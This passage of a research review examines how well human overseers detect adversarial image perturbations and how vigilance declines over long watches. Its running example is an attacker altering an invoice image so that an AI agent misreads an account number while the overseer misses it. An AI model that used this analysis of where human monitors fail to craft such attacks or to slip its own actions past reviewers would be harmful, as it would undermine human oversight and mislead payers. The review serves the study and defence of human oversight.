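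People could score 51% and still have some sensitivity to the changes, because same-or-different judgments are unusually hard. Even two views of an identical image leave slightly different impressions, so the observer has to decide whether the gap between them is larger than noise alone would produce, without knowing which image might be altered. In a standard model of the task, she answers "different" whenever the gap exceeds a cutoff. With a d′ of 0.4 and a cutoff of one standard deviation of the gap, she answers "different" for 33.6% of the pairs that differ and 31.7% of the pairs that match, which gives an overall score of 51%. In a forced choice between the same two images, she would score about 61%.

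### Rating how real an image looks

Some attacks recolor parts of a photograph or redraw it with an image generator. They do not limit ε, and instead rely on the result looking natural. Fazlija and colleagues developed SCOOTER, a method for testing whether such images look natural, and applied it to three attacks that change colors and three that use image generators.

Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The software drew the two sets at random, so participants could rarely compare an altered photograph with its original. Fazlija and colleagues screened people for color vision, understanding of the task and attention. Of the 599 people they invited, 346 provided usable ratings.

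Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, in which an attack passed only if the data showed that its images scored within 0.2 points of real photographs on average. This avoids the common mistake of concluding that people can't tell real and altered images apart because the average ratings show no statistically significant difference. A small study may find no such difference simply because it has too few participants.

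None of the six attacks went unnoticed. On a five-point scale, real photographs averaged 0.59 and altered ones −0.52 for the least visible attack, and 1.03 and −1.69 for the most visible. These averages are not enough to calculate d′, but the individual confidence ratings could be used to draw a receiver operating characteristic curve and estimate it. Fazlija and colleagues have published more than 34,000 of these ratings.

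Participants were also unsure about real photographs. In four of the experiments, their ratings of these photographs averaged between 0.9 and 1.03, close to "probably real". In the experiment with the least visible attack, the average was only 0.59. Participants in that experiment also took longer, about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. Different people took part in each experiment, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hard-to-spot changes make people doubt genuine images too. For an overseer, that would mean more false alarms or more time on each invoice.

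The target model may have made the attacks more visible than usual. Fazlija and colleagues used one trained to resist perturbations up to ε = 4, and they suggest that fooling it may have taken larger changes. The most visible attack fooled the model on 92% of the photographs, and the least visible on 8%. Across all six attacks, though, the more visible ones did not reliably fool the model more often.

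### Why results at the same ε disagree

Three of the experiments used the same definition of ε, so their results can be set side by side.

| Experiment | Task | ε | Altered images found | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Pairs of faces, with a "same" option | 4 | 35% | Could be zero |
| Xu and colleagues | Pairs of faces, with a "same" option | 8 | 60.8% | At least 0.39 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single images, half of them altered | 8 | 27.4% | 0.88 |
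| Redgrave and Czajka | Single bird photographs, four in five altered | 8 | Over 80% | At least 1.7 if false alarms were below 20% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pairs of faces, with a "same" option | 16 | 88.3% | At least 1.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single images, half of them altered | 16 | 42% | 1.85 |

Converting the detection rates to d′ removes much of the conflict between them. At ε = 16, rates of 88.3% and 42% imply similar sensitivities. At ε = 8, the estimates of d′ still range from a lower bound of 0.39 to probably 1.7 or more. An overseer limited to 1% false alarms would catch about 3% of altered images with a d′ of 0.39, 7% with 0.88 and 26% with 1.7. So the strict perceptual-limit view, in which people see nothing, is wrong at ε = 8, though it may still be close to the truth for an overseer who must keep false alarms rare.

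One possible reason for the remaining spread is whether participants could compare the altered image with the original. With the original, they only have to find a difference, but without it they must decide whether a faint speckle comes from the photograph, file compression or an attacker. Xu and colleagues' volunteers saw the two images side by side. Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw the original somewhere among their 50 images and could at best compare from memory. If having the original mattered most, Xu and colleagues' volunteers should have done best at ε = 8. Unless a great many of them answered "same", they did not, so something else must have worked against them.

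The structure of the perturbation is a strong candidate for explaining why people see some changes and miss others with the same ε. The ε limit restricts how much each pixel value can change, but not how many values change or in what pattern. The eye is less sensitive to very fine patterns than to somewhat coarser ones, so a change of eight steps can be invisible as pixel-sized grain but visible as a soft stripe.

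Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly in a second study. Ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attack methods, all at ε = 16, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the other two. These figures can't be read as detection rates, because every image was altered, although the instructions said that only half were, and each person had to pick exactly 20, so the four figures must average 50%. But ε, the task and the viewers were the same for all four methods, so the differences are hard to attribute to anything except the perturbations.

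Image content probably matters as well. Noise is easier to see against a clear sky than against gravel, where the texture hides it. People seem to have found more of the changes in bird photographs than in faces, even though smooth skin should expose a perturbation better than feathers do. The changes may have shown in the backgrounds of the bird photographs, which are often plain or blurred. None of these experiments varied only the content, so this remains a guess.

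Shrinking an image to fit a screen can weaken a perturbation. Software that halves an image's width and height typically averages each block of four pixels into one. If the four changes are independent and each is eight steps up or down, their average is typically about four steps. Redgrave and Czajka used small images, 224 pixels wide, while Xu and colleagues used high-resolution photographs and showed two on the screen at once. If the faces were shrunk for display, volunteers saw a weaker perturbation than the stated ε suggests.

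Viewing distance has a similar effect. Doubling it halves the angle that each pixel covers, so fine grain blurs away. Guo and colleagues had to estimate the size of their images in the visual field by assuming typical monitors and viewing distances. Fazlija and colleagues included only people on desktop computers, but still list differences in screen resolution as a weakness of their study.

Finally, it helps to know what to look for and where. Redgrave and Czajka gave their participants examples in advance. By contrast, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, found that none of 195 people noticed faint text on a phone screen unprompted. Of the 186 who viewed screenshots, 37.1% still could not see the text when told where to look, and about a fifth could make it out only after zooming in or raising the brightness. The remaining 41% or so could see it once they knew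 where it was, so they had overlooked it. For many of the others, it was probably below threshold.

Li and colleagues describe no comparison with a clean screenshot, so there is no false-alarm rate or d′. Some of the people who said they could see the text may have been going along with the suggestion. On first viewing, about 11% reported something odd, such as a missing back button, but none reported the text. That count of zero in 195 is statistically compatible with a true noticing rate of up to about 1.5%.

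The overseer in the accounts department is more like the phone users than like the people who judged birds, because nobody has shown her what an attack looks like or which part of the page to inspect. Laboratory values of d′ at a given ε therefore probably overstate how well she can detect an attack.

### Why ε and similarity scores do not measure visibility

Brightening every pixel of a photograph by eight steps is a change of ε = 8, and a viewer without the original would probably see an ordinary photograph. Adding eight steps to some pixels and subtracting eight from others, in a pattern of broad stripes, is also a change of ε = 8, but the stripes may be easy to see. Moving a picture of a black-and-white fence one pixel sideways can change some values by the full 255 steps, yet the picture looks the same. In these examples, changes with the same ε can differ in visibility, and the change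 with the largest ε is not the easiest to see.

Researchers often add a similarity score to make up for this. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions in two images, and a score of 1 means the images are identical. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images, and a score of 0 means they are identical. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) calculated both scores for a large collection of altered images.

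| ε | Average SSIM | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The scores confirm that larger perturbations distort the images more, but neither scale marks the point at which people begin to notice. A better score shows only that the measured distortion is lower, so Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call their perturbations imperceptible.

A more basic problem is that a single SSIM score for a pair of images cannot represent d′ for every viewer and viewing condition. A person's d′ for the same pair depends on whether she sees both images or only one, how long she has to look, how far away she sits and what she knows about the change.

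Fazlija and colleagues found that automatic image-quality scores ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order from their participants' ratings. When they combined eight quality measures, the attack that people found easiest to spot came first and the one that people found hardest to spot came second to last.

Several of these measures compare whole collections of images. The Fréchet distance, for example, summarizes the features of all the altered images and all the real ones, then measures how far apart the two summaries are. A collection of badly recolored photographs can have much the same overall statistics as the originals, even if every picture looks wrong.

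The number of images may also have distorted the ranking, because estimates of the Fréchet distance tend to be too high for small collections. The least visible attack succeeded on only about 240 photographs and had the highest, and so worst, distance, while the most visible succeeded on about 2,700 and had the lowest. The reversal may therefore reflect how often each attack worked as much as how its images looked.

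Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 scores that avoid that problem by comparing each altered image with its own original. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks.

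## Whether unnoticed image changes still affect human judgment

The residual-sensitivity view predicts that image changes can influence people who never report them.

Psychologists who study unconscious perception distinguish direct tasks, which ask people about a hidden signal, from indirect tasks, which ask about something else that the signal might influence, such as which of two pictures looks more like a cat. *Number processing outside awareness?* describes the usual experiment, in which a stimulus appears with a pattern that masks it. People do little better than chance when they try to classify the stimulus, but it changes how quickly they respond to a visible one that follows. Researchers typically infer from this that the hidden stimulus influenced people without their awareness.

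The first experiments with adversarial perturbations used changes that people could see, and later ones used much smaller changes.

### Brief exposures

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had 38 people classify photographs that appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. Each session used one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. With so little time, people made mistakes even on clean photographs, so a perturbation could change their answers.

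The perturbations had to fool ten neural networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer. Each network processed the photograph through a filter that imitated the uneven sharpness of human vision. Elsayed and colleagues chose an ε of 32 so that the perturbations would be large enough for people to notice.

To control for the possibility that any added noise causes mistakes, whatever its pattern, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. This kept the size of the pixel changes but broke their alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two other networks, while the unflipped ones fooled those networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

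People also made more mistakes with the unflipped perturbations. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with them than with the flipped ones. The same was true of 16 of 24 people for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. If flipping the perturbations made no difference, about half of each group should have been less accurate with the unflipped ones.

In another condition, neither answer was right. People might see an airplane that the software had altered to look like a dog, then have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, they chose the answer the alteration favored more than half the time. Poor image quality can't explain this, since it would not favor one wrong answer over the other. The bias was statistically reliable for quick answers but not for slow ones.

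Elsayed and colleagues showed that perturbations computed for machines can push people's judgments in the same direction, but people could see these perturbations. The researchers did not claim to have fooled people with unlimited time, who could generally still name the object.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people without a time limit. They told most of their 1,800 participants that a machine had given some images surprising labels, and asked them to guess the labels. The first experiment used 48 patterns of blobs and stripes that a network had confidently labeled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants chose between the network's label for an image and a random label from another image, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

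Across eight experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance. In one experiment, participants were asked "What is this?" with no mention of a machine, and the results hardly changed.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count people, not answers. With 48 possible labels, someone who matches the machine on just two of 48 images is above chance. By this count, about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on even half the images. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement for each experiment.

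| Images in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Possible answers | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
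| Photographs with noise in one corner | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 60% | 50% |

Participants' agreement with the network also depended on the alternative labels they were offered. The network labeled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. Most random alternatives are neither orange nor curved, so a participant can choose "volcano" by elimination. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". Across ten patterns with similarly competitive labels, agreement averaged 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. A separate group that chose among random labels reached 49.8%.

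They then made their own static-like images, which networks labeled with confidence. People matched these images to the networks' labels no better than chance, and selecting images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way did not help. With competing labels, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance.

Part of the original result still holds after the reply, because people did agree with the machine above chance on many images. But they seem to have done so by matching visible colors and shapes to the available answers, rather than by being influenced by something they overlooked. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could decipher the tiny changes that made a network call a panda a gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' example.

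The handwritten digits are the closest match to the account number on an invoice. Each digit had been altered until a network misclassified it, for example labeling a 4 as a 7. Participants tried to guess the network's wrong answer and were right 16% of the time, barely above chance, even though the alterations sometimes covered 14% of the pixels. In earlier work on these images, people still read the original digit. An overseer who saw an invoice altered this way would probably read the account number correctly and have little idea what the agent had read.

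### Smaller changes with unlimited viewing time

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) went on to test perturbations of the size that attackers use. Their Experiment 1 republishes the 2018 experiment on brief exposures, so it does not count as a replication. They estimate that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the unflipped perturbations than with the flipped ones.

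In a follow-up, 50 other people with unlimited time misclassified 13.5% of cat and dog images with the unflipped perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. This exposes a weakness in the earlier result, because at ε = 32 the perturbation may cover up details that people need to tell the animals apart.

Experiments 2 to 4 used an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. They could not base their choice on the photograph's original content, since both versions shared it. About 390 people took part in each experiment. Each completed 96 trials, plus eight with an obvious answer to check their attention.

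The experiments differed in how the software had altered the two versions:

| Experiment | The two versions | What the comparison rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more catlike to networks, and the same cat made less catlike | The content of the photograph | One version may just look sharper |
| 3 | An omelet altered toward "cat", and the same omelet with that perturbation flipped left to right | The size and overall statistics of the perturbation | People may pick the version that looks more distorted |
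| 4 | An omelet altered toward "cat", and the same omelet altered toward "truck" | A fixed preference for either version | People may interpret an odd question in different ways |

Experiment 4 gives the strongest evidence because participants answered two questions about the same kind of image pair. In some blocks they were asked to choose the more catlike version, and in others the more trucklike one. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted version would be right on one question and wrong on the other, averaging 50%. In Experiment 3, the version altered toward "cat" looked more distorted than its control, but a further test showed that this did not explain people's choices.

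In all three experiments, participants more often chose the version that the networks favored. Averaged over the four perturbation strengths (ε), they did so on about 54% of trials in Experiment 2 and 56% in Experiments 3 and 4. The effect grew with ε but was statistically reliable even at ε = 2. At that strength in Experiment 4, people chose the favored version on 52% of trials, while a neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

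Veerabadran and colleagues checked several other explanations. The result in Experiment 4 did not seem to come from a few unusual images, and people were no more sensitive to perturbations that stood out, such as texture in a plain sky. When people classified single altered images, they made few errors even at ε = 16. The perturbation affected their choices only when they could not answer from the obvious content of the picture.

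The design favored finding an effect. The software made perturbations that would survive rotation, shrinking and shifting, so they were less likely than ordinary ones to fade on a participant's screen. Participants also read in the instructions that researchers would compare their answers with a machine's. This may have encouraged them to search for unusual cues, though it gave no indication of which version to choose.

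### Whether people could detect what influenced them

Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This is consistent with the perturbations influencing people without their awareness, but a feeling of guessing is not a measure of sensitivity, because an observer at threshold, who is right three times in four, may also feel that she is guessing.

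To show that people respond to a change they can't detect, a researcher needs precise measurements of both how much the change influences them and how well they detect it. Suppose a change shifts an observer's choices from 50%, which is chance, to 52%, and she can detect it equally well. She would score 52% on a forced-choice detection test, but it takes about 2,500 judgments for that score to be two standard errors above chance. In a test of ordinary length, she would seem unable to see the change.

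Research on masked stimuli offers a better method. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* measured how much a hidden stimulus influenced participants and how well they could identify it, using the same accuracy scale for both. Each participant completed five or six one-hour sessions, or about 500 trials for each interval between stimuli. The hidden stimulus influenced everyone about equally, but their ability to identify it varied widely. Some were above chance at most intervals, while others were close to guessing. A similar test with altered photographs could show whether the people influenced by a perturbation are also the ones who can see it.

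### What a score of 52% is worth

By the forced-choice rule, 52% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07, and the network's 85.3% to about 1.5. An observer with a d′ of 0.07 who kept false alarms to 1% would catch about 1.2% of manipulations. Even that comparison is generous, because both versions in Experiment 4 were altered, so the 52% measures how often participants followed the perturbation, not how well they could tell a manipulated image from a clean one.

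The effect is also too small to measure in one person and appears only in the average of several hundred people. If the 96 trials were divided equally among the four strengths, each participant judged 24 pairs at ε = 2. Scores from guessing on 24 trials have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, five times the size of the effect.

A company might try to use the same averaging. Suppose n overseers judge the same pair of images and someone adds up their evidence. The difference between the two images becomes n times as large. If the overseers' errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of √n. Dividing one by the other gives

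pooled d′ = d′ × √n

The company would need about 180 overseers for each pair of images to raise d′ from 0.07 to 0.95, the level of an observer at threshold, and about 440 to match the network. Because 52% is rounded, the number needed to reach threshold could be between about 115 and 320. These estimates assume that each overseer reports how strong her impression was. If the company only counted votes, it would need about 285 people to reach threshold.

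People's errors are probably not independent. Veerabadran and colleagues found that some images swayed separate groups of people in the same direction, and to varying degrees. People have similar visual systems and experience of cats and trucks. If an image pushes most of them the wrong way, a larger group will only be more certain of the wrong answer.

If r is the correlation between any two overseers' errors, and all the overseers are equally sensitive, the formula becomes

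pooled d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of d′/√r. Even a tiny correlation has a large effect when each person contributes so little.

| Correlation between overseers' errors | Overseers needed to reach a d′ of 0.95 | Highest possible d′ with unlimited overseers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 180 | No limit |
| 0.001 | About 220 | 2.2 |
| 0.005 | About 1,900 | 1.0 |
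| 0.01 | Impossible | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | Impossible | 0.14 |

Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, measured how correlation between members' readings affects real groups of two to seven people. Each group looked at displays of nine gauges and decided together which of two sources the readings came from. A group's sensitivity (d′) rose as members joined and fell when their readings were correlated, as Sorkin and Dai's 1994 model of an ideal group predicts. Large groups also used their information less efficiently than pairs did. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* gives a more pessimistic result for groups that act on the first answers to come in. In its mathematical model, even modest correlations can make a majority vote among the earliest people to decide less accurate than one person chosen at random.

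An overseer in the accounts department has a different task from the experiment's participants. She sees one invoice, with no second version altered toward a different target. The experiment's question also named the target, whereas she doesn't know which digit an attacker wants the agent to misread. If the company had a clean copy of the invoice, software could compare the two files exactly, and the company wouldn't need 180 overseers to judge them.

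### Changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far larger effect by changing the networks that produced the perturbations. They trained networks on altered images with the correct labels, which makes a network harder to fool with small changes. They then computed perturbations that would fool these more robust networks and showed the perturbed images for a fifth of a second each to 119 participants, who chose from nine kinds of animal.

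With the strongest perturbations in the main experiments, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, did not work either, so the pattern of the change mattered, not just its size. The disruption was largely the same whether people saw the image for 0.1 seconds, 0.8 seconds or somewhere in between.

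These perturbations were much larger than those in the 52% result. Gaziv and colleagues used the same measure of size as Guo and colleagues, and set a limit of 30. A change of that size, spread evenly over one of their images, shifts each pixel value by about 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, ten times the maximum change at ε = 2. At a limit of 9, or about six steps, people chose the target animal only about 10% of the time. The researchers asked people what each image showed, not whether someone had altered it, so the experiment does not establish how many participants noticed anything wrong.

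There is some informal evidence of similar effects at ε = 8. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a network whose responses seemed closely aligned with human perception. It reports that the perturbations in successful attacks "not infrequently affected human perception in similar ways". The researchers based this on their own inspection of the images, not an experiment, and the images were only 32 pixels wide, so altering a few pixels can change a great deal.

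Robust networks still do not reliably predict what people see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks disagreed. For example, one network favored "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each of the four networks tested predicted individual answers about half the time, while the majority choice of other participants predicted them about 86% of the time.

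The average had to be 50%, because every answer agreed with one of the two networks and disagreed with the other. None of the four networks did noticeably better than the rest, which is more informative than the average. On the same images, 17 other robust networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, and people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An attacker who uses a robust network to mislead people will therefore often misjudge how people see an image. But the 60% success rate in the animal experiment shows that the network can be useful without closely matching human vision.

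### Overseers who share the agent's error

The experiments support the residual-sensitivity view on one point, since human vision picks up some information from perturbations even at ε = 2. But this sensitivity gives an overseer almost no help in detecting an attack, because it is weak and appears only when she has a second version of the image and a question that names the attacker's target.

The same sensitivity could also lead her to repeat the agent's error. At ε = 2, the perturbation would affect her choice only when she was almost undecided, perhaps over a blurred digit that could be a 3 or an 8. If 10,000 people each faced one such choice, and the effect were as large as in the laboratory, about 5,200 would choose the attacker's digit, compared with 5,000 without the perturbation.

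An attacker who designed the perturbation to also mislead the overseer might do much better, as the results with robust networks suggest. But the participants in those experiments were looking at pictures of animals, not checking documents. It isn't clear how well the method would work on printed numbers, which are less ambiguous than a briefly shown picture of an animal.

Elsayed and colleagues ask whether a successful perturbation fools people or turns the image into a picture of something else. Either way, the company's payment goes to the wrong account. Reading the account number before the software displays the agent's answer protects the overseer from automation bias but not from this kind of attack, because she and the agent are reading the same altered pixels. She would need to compare the number with a source the attacker has not touched, such as the company's own record of the supplier's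 account.

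## What a long watch does to detection

Participants in most of the image experiments made about a hundred judgments or fewer, but the overseer in the accounts department checks 500 payments a day. The working-conditions view predicts that she will miss more manipulations as a session goes on, including some she could easily see. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. They have studied it since the 1940s and still disagree about what causes it.

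### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft watched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer a watch lasted, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948.

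Mackworth designed a task as monotonous as watching a radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or one in a hundred movements.

Participants sat alone for up to two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. *Perception and Communication* (Broadbent, 1958) reports that Mackworth found a similar fall with a simulated radar screen and with a listening task in which people reported unusually long tones. Air force records of submarine detections showed a similar rapid drop on real patrols.

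Later experiments confirmed the pattern. In many tasks the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. But Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that this group-average curve seldom fits individuals well, so an employer can't use it to set a safe shift length for one overseer.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in detection. When two people alternated half-hour turns, detection stayed roughly constant, so a half-hour rest was enough for a full recovery. Detection also stayed at its initial level for the full two hours when participants got feedback over a loudspeaker after each double jump on whether they had caught or missed it.

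One hour into the watch, a caller phoned the participant and asked them to do even better for the rest of the test. Performance returned to its original level, then declined over the next half hour. However, participants who had to listen for the phone did worse overall.

Mackworth gave some participants a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and told them to be especially alert at that point and to expect more signals. Their detection fell just as it did without this advance warning. Since the phone message also urged people to try harder, encouragement alone doesn't explain why the call worked. The call may have helped because it interrupted the watch, but Mackworth's conditions don't separate the interruption from the message.

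### Three explanations for the fall

An overseer who catches fewer manipulations late in a session may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion. Or her attention may lapse, so that her response to some items does not depend on what is on the screen.

These explanations predict different patterns of hits and false alarms. The figures in the following table are invented. The overseer starts with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0.5, and in every case her hit rate falls from 69% to 60%.

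| What changes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of the watch) | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.5 | 60% | 10.6% | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Criterion rises to 0.75 | 60% | 4.0% | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| She ignores 13% of items | 60% | 5.8% | 1.8 | 0.66 |

An overseer whose attention lapses on 13% of items reports none of them, so her hits and false alarms fall in the same proportion. The standard formulas then give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither changed while she was paying attention. Klein and Feltmate (2025) make the same point about any period in which an observer stops responding, in their history of the field, *The vigilance decrement*.

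### Early experiments on sensitivity

Researchers began applying signal detection theory to long watches in the early 1960s. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported in 1963 that people's criterion rose during a watch while their sensitivity (d′) did not fall. But Klein and Feltmate point out that the hit rate didn't fall in that study either, so there was no decrement to explain. In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory had participants watch a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and say whether each flash was slightly brighter than usual and how sure they were. Again, d′ did not fall.

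Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion, also in 1963. Their participants watched a clock hand that moved steadily but sometimes paused briefly. Sensitivity fell as the session went on, even in a forced-choice version of the task. A stricter criterion can't easily explain that decline, because forced choice largely removes the criterion's influence.

Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity (d′) falls only in tasks that need difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate reject this because Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a decline whether their task was easy (a d′ of 3) or hard (a d′ of 1), and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were of intermediate difficulty. Task speed was a better candidate explanation. In 1965, Jane Mackworth had people watch for brighter flashes and found that d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly.

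By 1977, John Swets had reviewed about 30 further applications of signal detection theory. Observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion during the watch, which often accounted for the entire fall in hits. Where the drop in d′ was statistically significant, it was about 20%.

Raja Parasuraman (1979) proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. He tested this by playing sounds at 15 or 30 a minute over three 15-minute blocks. In one task, the sounds were bursts of noise and the target was a burst containing a tone, so listeners could judge each burst by itself. In the other, the sounds were tones and the target was slightly louder, so listeners had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, but sensitivity declined only when listeners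 compared tones from memory at 30 a minute.

In Parasuraman's second experiment, participants watched a pair of flashing lights. When the target was one light dimming, they could compare it with the other, and d′ held steady. When both lights dimmed together, they had only their memory of the normal brightness for comparison, and d′ fell.

See and colleagues (1995) then combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions, and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. The mean effect size was 0.71, meaning that the drop from the first period to the last was 0.71 times the typical random variation in the scores. They concluded that sensitivity fell much more often than researchers had believed, and not only in fast tasks that rely on memory. One of the larger average effects, 0.91, came from seven conditions in which events were slow and the task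 did not require comparison from memory.

### When false alarms are close to zero

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks may be an artefact of measurement. Like Skinner and Giesbrecht, they point out that if an observer already makes almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can reduce only hits.

Another invented example shows how this distorts d′. Two overseers each inspect 20 manipulated and 200 clean items early in a watch, and the same numbers later. The calculation applies Landy's half-trial correction to every count.

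| Invented case | Early hits | Early false alarms | Early d′ | Late hits | Late false alarms | Late d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent false alarms | 14 of 20 | 13 of 200 | 2.0 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 200 | 2.0 |
| No false alarms | 14 of 20 | 0 of 200 | 3.3 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 200 | 2.8 |

Both overseers lose four hits. For the overseer with frequent false alarms, the formula correctly shows that the loss comes from a stricter criterion. For the other, it gives a fall in sensitivity of about 15%, but her results are also what we would expect if her d′ stayed at 4 while her criterion rose from 1.5 to 2. Before that rise, she would raise a false alarm on only about one clean item in 4,300, so a block of 200 would almost never contain a false alarm.

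To support their argument, Thomson and colleagues had participants watch a series of words and report any four-legged animal. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, but for a second group they included animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the researchers analyzed all the words. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter criterion remained.

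Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that this experiment was unsuited to the question and that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked decades of evidence. They also pointed out that a lack of false alarms distorts both the measured criterion and the measured sensitivity, since both are calculated from the same two rates. In the invented example, the second overseer's true criterion rose by 0.5, but the formula gives a rise of about 0.25. When false alarms are rare, it therefore remains uncertain whether the decrement reflects a loss of sensitivity or only a higher criterion.

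The reply is weaker where Fraulini and colleagues note that many studies found a decline with A′, a measure of sensitivity that supposedly needs fewer assumptions than d′. Klein and Feltmate describe later simulations in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though the simulated observer's true d′ was constant. If a stricter criterion can lower both measures, their agreement is poor evidence that sensitivity declined.

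### Evidence from psychometric curves

A yes-no task with one signal strength yields only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which are too few numbers to separate sensitivity, criterion and lapses. To separate them, McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied signal strength and compared the psychometric curves from the first and last blocks of a watch.

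Each explanation changes the curve differently. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, because the observer needs a stronger signal before she says "yes". Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an observer who isn't paying attention will miss even an obvious signal. The bottom of the curve shows how often she says "yes" without looking.

McCarley and Yamani tested 99 young adults and found evidence for a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses. Later work supports the criterion and lapses more consistently than the loss of sensitivity:

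- Shannon Gyles and colleagues repeated the test online in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021). The evidence was decisive for lapses and strong for a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" for lower sensitivity.
- Román-Caballero and colleagues fitted similar curves to existing data from 553 people in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2022). An earlier analysis had found a loss of sensitivity in those data. In the new one, lapses explained it.
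- In a preregistered replication, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

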